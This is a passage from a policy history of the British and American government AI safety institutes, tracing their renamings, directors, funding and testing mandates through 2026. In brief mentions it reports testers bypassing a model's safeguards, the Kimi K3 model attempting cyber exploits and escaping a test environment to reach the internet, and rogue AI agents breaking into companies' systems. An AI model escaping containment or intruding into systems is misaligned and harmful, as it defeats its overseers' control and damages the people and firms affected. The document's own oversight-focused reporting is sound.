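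Another criticism is that a security body excludes the public. Rachovitsa observed that the institute's public materials had moved away from the phrases "societal impacts" and "public accountability". Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a more general argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, drawing on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy experts measure a risk, while society, through its representatives and regulators, decides how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have taken over that decision, helped by an arms-race mentality. They were writing mainly about American defence. They also criticise the safety movement, so restoring the institute's old name would not satisfy them.

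The argument partly holds for the UK institute. In 2023 the government promised to share information with civil society and the wider public, and suggested a process for anyone to report harms from AI. The renamed institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some secrecy is unavoidable when staff work out how to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax, and the founding document already limited publication to what was safe to share. The institute also still publishes regularly, including about its own accident.

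Rost defines accountability by three conditions: outsiders can observe what a body does, some forum can make it justify its conduct, and that forum can impose consequences. The institute's publications partly meet the first condition, but Parliament has had more trouble with the second. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting it had requested almost two months earlier had still not been confirmed. One slow reply is weak evidence, particularly as the government was reorganising at about that time. Computer Weekly reported that a minister under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told Parliament the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move may give the institute more influence within government, but it may also make it less clear which committee should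 question it.

Bhatti complained that the government had changed too little. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" to collect and spread good practice in using AI, and she doubted that a body devoted to narrow risks still mattered when China, France and the United States were all promoting adoption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, took the opposite view. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes him as saying, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on". Demand for people who can test dangerous models has since risen with the models' abilities, which supports Carson's view. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want to widen the institute's role to include helping British firms that test and certify AI, but they advise against putting it in charge of public-sector AI adoption.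 They argue that its technical staff are its most important asset and should not be spread too thin.

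## The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced the US institute's new name on 3 June 2025. In the seven months since Donald Trump's election, the institute's first director had left, Trump had revoked the presidential order it was founded to carry out, and it had come close to losing most of its staff. It had been weaker than the British institute from the start. Congress had never authorized it or voted it any money, so the Commerce Department paid for it from its existing budget, with what the political philosopher Rob Reich called "couch change" in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). Reich worked there on loan from Stanford University from April 2024 until January 2025, and thought one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing.

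### The attempt to make the institute permanent

Supporters tried to protect the institute by statute in autumn 2024. On 9 September the Republican Jay Obernolte and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* in the House of Representatives. It would have set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability inside NIST to do testing for six years, with $10 million for the first year. The institute's allies had dropped "safety" from the name two months before the election, though they kept it last in the bill's list of duties, "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety". The bill would also have barred public agencies from regulating a company with information it had given the center, and barred the center from requiring anyone to share data.

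OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), and the committee passed it two days after it was introduced. In October the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, and Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the leaders of both chambers in a letter to authorize the institute before the end of the year (ITI and ARI, 2024). More than 60 other organizations signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. TechNet, an opponent of SB 1047, and Bhatti's Center for Data Innovation also signed. The signers warned that without an institute of its own, the United States would "risk letting other countries write the rules".

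TechNet could hold both positions because the institute's tests were voluntary. Reich thought companies benefited a good deal from them, because they could truthfully say that they weren't just evaluating themselves and could cite the outside tests if a disaster led to lawsuits. He worried at the time that the institute might start to look like a certification agency, and he and his colleagues repeatedly said that it was not one.

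The Senate had its own version, the Future of AI Innovation Act, sponsored by the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young. Axios reported that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, killed it, contending that it would help the Biden administration over-regulate AI. In December Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) found that NIST's work on AI still had supporters in both parties. Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-led the Senate's AI caucus, praised it as an efficient way to provide technical services to the whole government. But Cruz was about to chair the Commerce Committee, and the institute still had no statute authorizing it when the new administration took office.

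### The national security taskforce

On 20 November 2024, fifteen days after Trump's victory, the institute launched a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The institute would chair the taskforce, whose other members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a plan to develop new tests together, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber-attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

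President Biden had ordered most of the taskforce's work in a national security memorandum of 24 October, twelve days before the election (White House 2024), and NIST wrote that the taskforce carried out that memorandum. These documents suggest that the institute was not remaking itself for the incoming administration, although the project suited an office that feared closure by a president-elect who had promised to repeal Biden's AI order.

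Biden instructed the institute to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release, and to test at least two within 180 days. The institute already had agreements to do this. NIST had announced in August, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could assist cyber-attacks, and the Department of Energy had the same time to seek similar tests for nuclear and radiological dangers. Any agency that tested a model had to send the institute its results within 30 days. A committee was an obvious way to coordinate this work.

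Still, the section of the memorandum that orders these tests does not mention a taskforce, so officials may have settled the title, date and wording of the announcement after the election, perhaps with Trump in mind. The taskforce's subjects omit privacy, discrimination and bias, and freedom of expression, all of which Biden had told the institute to consider where appropriate. That omission would fit this reading, but it is weak evidence because nuclear laboratories and cyber agencies would be odd places to study discrimination. The date also has an ordinary explanation, since the institute was hosting the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco that day. The election may have affected how TRAINS was presented, but the memorandum had ordered the testing before the election.

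The emphasis on national security began even earlier. Reich traced it to the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023, which mainly concerned biological and chemical weapons, nuclear risks, cyber-attacks and a model's ability to copy itself. He also thought people worried about human extinction had earlier learned to talk about "catastrophic risk" instead, and to show officials demonstrations of biological weapons capabilities, because this caught the attention of the national security establishment. He could not name anyone who had planned this change. If he is right, advocates had linked the extinction and national security frames, which Snow and colleagues call "frame bridging", before the institute had any opponents to placate.

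### Why many Republicans distrusted "AI safety"

The institute's reputation did not suit a Republican administration, although its subject matter should have. Shortly after the election, Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, offered an explanation in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that the Biden administration used every policy to advance all its other priorities, so "AI safety" came to include racial bias, misinformation and the environment as well as catastrophes.

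Ball's main example was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST. It sorts AI bias into three categories and suggests that developers consult environmental groups and civil society organizations, among many others. Ball had no great objection to it as advice, but legislators had then cited it in SB 1047 and in several state bills and laws on AI bias, some of which made it a minimum standard for compliance. Many Republicans concluded that AI safety was a "progressive cultural cause" or another form of censorship by technology companies, a view Ball thought was "not wholly wrong", and some wanted to disband the institute.

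By March 2025 Ball was trying to persuade the institute's critics that they had the wrong target. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* he wrote that its staff mostly worried about catastrophes, and that he knew of no document from them that he would call "woke". Critics had blamed AI safety policy when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Founding Fathers, and many people in Washington believed that the institute was involved in this sort of thing. Ball attributed the preoccupation with bias and misinformation to NIST, the institute's parent agency. He wanted the institute preserved and its budget increased.

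Ball was arguing a case, which gave him a reason to stress the distance between the institute and its parent. His account is complicated by the October memorandum, in which Biden told the institute to address discrimination and bias in its voluntary tests. That gave Republicans who read it some reason for suspicion. But the institute's two published evaluations support Ball. These evaluations, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December, covered biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. The first also examined the model's safeguards, which testers bypassed with publicly known methods, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025).

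A spokesman for Cruz made a different complaint, telling Axios that the senator and his Republican committee colleagues saw the institute as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'". Hearing that the institute ignores bias and concentrates on catastrophes will not persuade people who hold that view, because they doubt the catastrophic risks. Ball's account explains the other Republican objection well but hardly explains this one.

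### Repeal, departures and threatened dismissals

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term and issued his own three days later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it and had not reversed that decision, but it no longer had the support of a presidential order. The new order gave officials 180 days to review everything done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered American dominance in AI. The national security adviser also had to review Biden's national security memoranda, including the one that had given the institute its testing duties.

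Elizabeth Kelly, the director, left on 5 February. She had helped write the revoked order as an economic adviser to Biden (Whitford, 2025, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*), and officials that close to one president seldom stay long under the next. In her parting message, she said the institute's mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation" (Insurance Journal, 2025, carrying a Reuters report). She may have chosen the word "innovation" for the new administration, but in the same message she looked forward to her colleagues' work on "the science of AI safety". Reich, who had left in January, believed that Kelly and the few others who left had done so by choice. NIST's own director had left at the start of the year, so both bodies lacked permanent leaders when the next threat came.

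On 19 February, a week after a summit in Paris to which the institute's staff were not invited, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The targets were workers on probation, usually those in their first year, who are easier for the government to dismiss than other staff. The institute was so new that nearly everyone there was on probation. Critics interviewed in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) thought the plan self-defeating. Brad Carson called it "a gift to China", and Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the savings would be trivial.

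Axios left open whether officials had targeted the institute for its work or only because its staff were recent hires. The pattern of the cuts favours the second explanation. The administration was dismissing probationary workers across the federal government, and NIST's semiconductor programme expected to lose more than half its people, although nobody had accused it of censorship. Cuts based on length of service would have hit any fifteen-month-old office hard. But the semiconductor programme was also a Biden project, so the comparison does not rule out general hostility to his legacy.

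The dismissals at the institute did not happen. Ball reported in early March that the threat had passed, and Reich said much the same a few days later, though he still feared that blunt cuts might "disembowel" the institute by accident. Several things may have helped. Axios reported that Young, Rounds and their fellow Republican Jerry Moran had resisted gutting NIST, and its sources had expected technical staff to be spared, which would have included everyone at the institute. The White House personnel office had revised its memo to make clear that it was not ordering agencies to fire probationary staff. Lutnick had praised NIST's understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach based on standards. The accounts don't include the name of whoever made the decision. According to all of them, the institute kept testing models for national security risks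 throughout, and no company withdrew from its voluntary commitments.

NIST changed what it asked of the institute's outside partners, a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other groups that helped it develop guidelines. In March, Wired reported that a revised partnership agreement had dropped the term "AI safety" and added the aim of reducing "ideological bias". The second phrase came from Trump's January order and was in the agreement within two months.

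Whether the edit was accommodation or imposed change depends on who initiated it. If NIST's officials made it unprompted, to get through the review of Biden-era policies, it was a clear case of what Oliver calls acquiescence. If the instruction came from the Commerce Department or the White House, they had little choice. A month earlier, the British government had told its institute not to work on bias at all, whereas the American agreement still covered bias but changed which kind mattered.

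### The discarded draft name

On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the name would change within days, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. Five days later, Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

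The draft is the best evidence about the name. It shows that until shortly before the announcement, someone in the administration was ready to keep the word "safety", or had at least considered it. If the institute's work had changed so much that "safety" no longer described it, the drafters would presumably have noticed, so it seems more likely that someone senior objected to the word itself. But the source may have seen a version that officials had already abandoned before rewriting the name and the duties together in the last round. The final list does include duties that go beyond "largely the same".

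It is also not known who proposed the draft name. Staff who wanted to keep the word "safety" could have offered "Safety and Leadership" as a compromise, adding a word the administration liked, in which case a superior overruled them. The name could equally have come from Lutnick's own office, where staff would have routinely drafted several options. Either way, the department's statement describes the reform as Lutnick's plan, made under Trump's direction.

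The institute's abbreviation changed from AISI to CAISI. In a July opinion article, Carvao (2025) called this a "one-letter shift", but in his view it marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition.

### Lutnick's statement and the centre's duties

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long passed "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is hard to defend as a description of the institute, which had no regulatory powers. He may have been thinking of Biden's AI policy as a whole, which did include regulation. Biden's order had used the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national emergencies and defence, to make companies share their test results with the government, and Brookings noted that many people had criticized this.

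Lutnick was more relaxed that evening at a black-tie dinner for the AI industry. According to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he described the centre as "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards". The network, which hosted the dinner, wrote that Trump was closing the old institute. The department used the word "reform", and its list of duties supports that description. The table compares those duties with the testing section of Biden's October memorandum.

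| Subject | Biden's instructions, October 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Primary government contact for AI developers | Primary government contact for industry |
| Testing | Voluntary and unclassified, before and after release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations; release not mentioned |
| Named dangers | Cyber, biological, chemical, system autonomy | Cyber, biological, chemical |
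| Rights | Privacy, discrimination and bias, freedom of expression | Not mentioned |
| Guidance | Safety, security and trustworthiness | Security, and help with voluntary standards |
| Foreign AI systems | No specific task | Capabilities, adoption, hidden backdoors, foreign influence |
| Foreign regulation | No specific task | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" rules abroad |
| Reports | At least one a year to the president | Not mentioned |

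The first three rows are so similar that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) probably draws on the memorandum or something derived from it. The centre would keep working with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, as the TRAINS taskforce already did. NIST kept the taskforce and later enlarged it. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* likewise reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue, with more attention to AI's commercial potential.

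The work on rights and discrimination was the most predictable loss, and losing it may have affected the institute little, since it had published no evaluation on the subject. Another loss was the authentication of AI-generated content, which the Commerce Department had named as one of the institute's purposes in 2023 but Lutnick's list does not include. Kelly had spoken of marking synthetic content so that people could tell it from real content.

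The omission of "system autonomy" matters more for the question of loss of control. Biden had wanted the institute to test whether models could carry out malicious behaviour by themselves, or automate the development of other dangerous models. Lutnick wrote that the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as" cyber, biological and chemical ones. "Such as" leaves room for autonomy. "Demonstrable" seems to narrow the scope, though Obernolte's bill had applied the same word to safety risks without excluding much, since it also called for research on risks "across several timescales". Lutnick gave no assurance on this point, unlike Kyle, who had given one to Parliament, but a press release does not reliably show what engineers test.

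His reference to "censorship" addressed Republicans who thought AI safety was a progressive cause, and his reference to "demonstrable risks" addressed those who, like Cruz, thought it was alarmist.

The new duties on foreign systems were probably partly a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model matched one of OpenAI's best in January 2025 at what seemed a fraction of the cost. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. A security firm then found that R1 was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and material on chemical and biological weapons. All of this happened after Biden signed his memorandum. A government of either party might well have asked its testers to look at Chinese models after these events, so the addition can be explained without hostility to "safety".

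Resisting foreign regulation was a more political task, and an unusual one for a laboratory. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* concluded that the centre sought "capture" of international standards rather than cooperation, but conceded that the old institute had also been a place for the United States to "flex its dominance". The October letter to Congress supports that point. The companies and advocates who signed it had recommended the institute partly as a way to keep American influence over standards, an aim that Lutnick stated more bluntly.

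### Opponents in office and supporters in industry

If part of the organized opposition caused the change, it was an unusual part. Meyer and Staggenborg would expect it to be defending a threatened interest, but the institute threatened hardly any commercial interest, and dozens of companies, including some that opposed binding rules, had asked Congress to make the institute permanent. Andreessen Horowitz did not sign the October letter, but neither did many firms that had no quarrel with the institute. News reports on the draft and final names do not trace either one to an investor or a lobbyist.

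The institute's known opponents were politicians. Cruz blocked the bill, Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, and some Republicans wanted to abolish the institute. They objected to what they took "AI safety" to mean, and from January 2025 their party had the power to act on that objection. The countermovement explanation therefore accounts fairly well for the removal of "safety" from the name, but it is a weak explanation of what happened to the institute's work. Industry's support is consistent with this account of the name change, because the companies had never defended the word. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had endorsed a bill that left it out of the name. They wanted a federal body that tested models by agreement, and they got one. When Lutnick made his announcement, ITI welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing, CIO Dive reported.

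The institute's allies in Congress made the clearest concessions, some of them before the election. Young said in 2024 that he would reintroduce his bill even if he had to change the institute's name or edit the text "to accommodate the needs or concerns of anyone". In February 2025 he held the bill back until he knew what the administration wanted. Obernolte, who promised that same month to reintroduce his own bill, is a less certain case. His bill contains no explanation of its choice of name, and as a Republican he may simply have preferred "reliability". Brookings, which wanted to keep the institute, called "safety" a misnomer that evoked "science fantasy fears". By the spring of 2025, many of the institute's defenders were offering to drop the word "safety" to preserve the institute's work.

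Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name but kept most of its work, which looks like the bargain offered earlier. But he did not need that offer. He chose a name that neither Obernolte nor the earlier draft had suggested, and he acted seven weeks before the 180-day review was due to end. Nothing public shows that the institute's staff asked for the change or that anyone consulted them. The staff are known to have kept testing models for dangers that the new administration also cared about, and Reich thought this narrow focus had helped to protect them. They had the same focus under Biden, so it is difficult to call it a concession.

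The evidence suggests that Trump and Lutnick imposed the new name and duties, and that the allies made this easier for them by going along with it, which left no one to fight over the name. The senators who resisted cuts probably did more to protect the centre's work, because it could not have tested anything without technical staff.

Axios had suggested in May that funding would reveal more about the administration's priorities than the centre's name would. Trump had proposed cutting NIST's budget, and several important people had already left the agency. In its otherwise warm response to Lutnick, ITI urged the administration to work with Congress so that NIST and the centre would have "the necessary resources".

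## The US centre in 2026: halted reports, changes of director and a second new name

The centre had ten fairly quiet months under its new name. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump gave it new work, including research on how far Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. That September the centre published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for the 2026 fiscal year. For a while, giving up the word "safety" seemed to have saved the institute's work. But between April and July 2026, the centre lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish.

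By early 2026, the centre was describing its purpose in largely commercial terms. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas. Two concerned the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, one concerned competition with China, and the other two were secure deployment and the protection of American AI from adversaries. The list did not include tests for dangerous capabilities.

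Demand for those tests rose in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the centre test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements restored in writing the pre-release testing that Lutnick had left out of his 2025 statement. Later in May, the department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July. Transformer is an AI policy publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also supports work on AI safety.

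### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, was briefly the centre's director in April. According to the Washington Post, the White House fired him. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cited the Post in a letter saying that Burns was ousted four days into his tenure and that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility to Anthropic (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also gave Burns's ties to the company as the reason.

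The Commerce Department gave the conservative Daily Signal a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal corrected its article, which had first said that Burns would leave the centre.

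The two versions could describe the same few days, since a director in his first week is presumably still onboarding. But they differ over who made the decision and why, and the department gave no reason. One obvious possible reason was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk.

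But not everyone in the administration was hostile to Anthropic. On 17 April, Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, was about to discuss Mythos with Dario Amodei. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly already using the model. And someone in the government had been willing to choose a former Anthropic employee. Burns probably did lose the job because he had worked at Anthropic, but the objection seems to have come from only one part of the administration.

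His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Rozen of Reuters, though a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. When the department introduced Fall as the centre's next director in April, it didn't mention a time limit. Khanna wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted Fall too, but Axios and Reuters described his departure as a resignation.

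Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as head of NIST three weeks earlier and kept that job. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It still had not done so in November, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

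The centre also remained poorly funded. The Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it included half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It put the British figure at almost six times that. Both ratios imply that Britain was spending roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times the staff. The American centre still had some well-regarded specialists, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who kept the title of head of AI safety after the word "safety" was removed from the centre's name.

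### What the order of 2 June gave to the security agencies

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 responded to models that could find and exploit flaws in software. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention the centre. The testing provisions give Commerce, the centre's parent department, only a consulting role.

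| Task in the order | Who leads | Role of Commerce and NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities, and a threshold for "covered frontier models" | Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Consulted |
| Deciding whether a particular model is covered | Director of the NSA | Not listed |
| Voluntary framework for early access to covered models | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Consulted |
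| Clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws | Treasury | Not listed |

Biden had also ordered classified testing, but alongside the institute's unclassified tests. Trump's order made the classified tests decisive and left out the unclassified ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the order as a continued shift from AI safety to AI security.

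Federal policy still addressed loss of control, however. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires AI systems adopted by defence and intelligence agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

### Why the reports stopped

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story, in which unnamed sources identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The centre would keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government. The sources linked the pause to a growing fear that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons.

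Security is a plausible reason, because a public report on how well a model breaks into computers could help attackers choose their tools. Officials who had just classified one set of cyber results would also naturally hesitate to publish another. But the British institute published its findings on Mythos despite the same danger.

The American pause was not complete either. In July the centre and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered the subject that the order had classified. It reported that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits. There was a decent security case for an exception, because Kimi K3's developer was about to let anyone download the model and defenders needed a warning. But officials had also wanted the centre to publicize the weaknesses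 of Chinese models.

Khanna also complained that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, citing press reports. Secrecy about hacking cannot explain this gap, since such findings would hardly help a hacker. The AI Action Plan had also asked for them, though only "as appropriate".

Hostility to Anthropic explains Burns's removal much better than it explains the pause, which applied to every company's models. But the two disputes overlapped. In the same week as the Journal's report, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its Mythos and Fable models went offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed much of this to personality clashes, while a White House official said "our hands were tied". The centre appears to have tested the model only days earlier, according to Transformer, and officials briefed Fall on what it could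 do. Neither the test nor the briefing seems to have affected the decision much.

There is clearer evidence that opponents of regulation influenced the order than that they influenced the pause. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the final version allows up to 30. The law firm Pillsbury noted reports that officials had edited the order to address industry concerns. Trump also included a clause that bars reading the testing section as authorizing mandatory licensing. If these reports are right, he made concessions to industry before signing. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticized the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests".

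No report traces the pause to a company or investor. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre a week earlier. David Sacks, the investor who had done most to shape the administration's light approach to regulation, had already stepped back from daily work on AI. By then officials were also imposing restrictions that opponents of regulation would normally fight. Besides the controls on Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, Semafor reported.

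That leaves rivalry inside the government, which the Journal's sources described openly. They called the order a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and some officials complained that it gave a new group the work the centre was already doing. Nine days later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the two men were quarrelling. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency. The evidence best fits a contest over who would control testing, in which security was both a real concern and a useful argument. Most of that evidence comes from anonymous officials with a stake in the contest.

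The 2025 renaming could not have helped much against opponents like these. Lutnick's new name was a response to complaints about censorship and alarmism, and nobody is known to have made either complaint against the centre in 2026. The centre lost ground because opponents objected to its new director's former employer, because its findings had become sensitive, and because stronger departments wanted to take over its work. Perhaps it would have fared worse under the old name, but the association with safety persisted, since the Daily Signal and the Associated Press both still described it in headlines as an AI safety body.

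### The framework nobody has published

Officials met the order's 1 August deadline for designing the voluntary framework with AI developers. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was ready. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House would not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. It also would not reveal who had read the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

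Most of what is known about the contents therefore comes from Trump's instructions in the order. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests concern hacking abilities. The order does not tell agencies to test for biological weapons or loss of control under the framework, even though the announcement came weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems.

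The threshold for a covered model is the most important missing detail. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a narrow definition, a short review or a developer's refusal to take part could each leave dangerous models untested. Outsiders cannot check whether the definition is too narrow or the review too short while the document is secret.

Secrecy also favours large developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that they had seen the rules in advance while open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. A small developer cannot prepare for a test whose terms only its larger competitors know. Keeping the benchmarks secret is reasonable, because developers could train their models to do well on known questions, but this reason hardly applies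 to the procedure for submitting a model.

CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

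### Support in Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the publication halt within weeks. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He wanted the centre and the NSA to work together, and did not dispute the NSA's new role. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that they had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

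Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, asking for the specific justification for removing both directors, deleting the web page and blocking the reports. He also relied heavily on competition with China. He reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment that month and reached the open internet, and he presented this clear case of a model exceeding its limits as a reason to watch Chinese models more closely. Like Kyle's letter in Britain, Khanna's treated loss of control as a matter of national security.

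A Republican and a Democrat thus defended the centre on similar grounds. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte again left "safety" out of the name, proposing the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would replace "Standards" with "Security" and keep the abbreviation CAISI. A statute would make it harder for a secretary or president to close the centre, but would not by itself oblige anyone to act on the centre's findings.

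The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer gives a different reason, a procedural rule that stops bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some legislators had discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, arguing that the Commerce Department's main task of promoting business can conflict with testing products for danger.

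The centre's opponents in 2025 included the Republican chairman of a Senate committee. A year later, no member of the House committee from either party voted against making the centre permanent. The vote is good evidence that the centre's troubles did not come from a broad political campaign against it.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The centre's next new name came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" and had nothing to do with these events. He had complained about the word in July 2025 and returned to the subject several times over the following year. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the idea from that first remark through a poll on Trump's social network to a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, where Trump announced the term "Super Intelligence". A week later he signed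 an order telling the executive branch to use it, or "SI", wherever the law allowed. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

If a change is imposed from above, other bodies under the same superior should change too, and they did. A State Department official told diplomats to replace the old term in all their documents. The National Science Foundation now describes itself as a major funder of SI research on a page titled *Super Intelligence*. By 30 September, the day after the order, NIST had changed its own topic page, *Super intelligence*, which dates from 2017. Compliance was uneven, however. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that half of the 12 projects listed in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" had "AI" in their names.

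The renaming also reached diplomats and science grants, so it needs no explanation specific to AI safety. Trump defined Super Intelligence as everything that federal law already called artificial intelligence, so the centre's subject stayed the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in government, now for "commercial SI systems".

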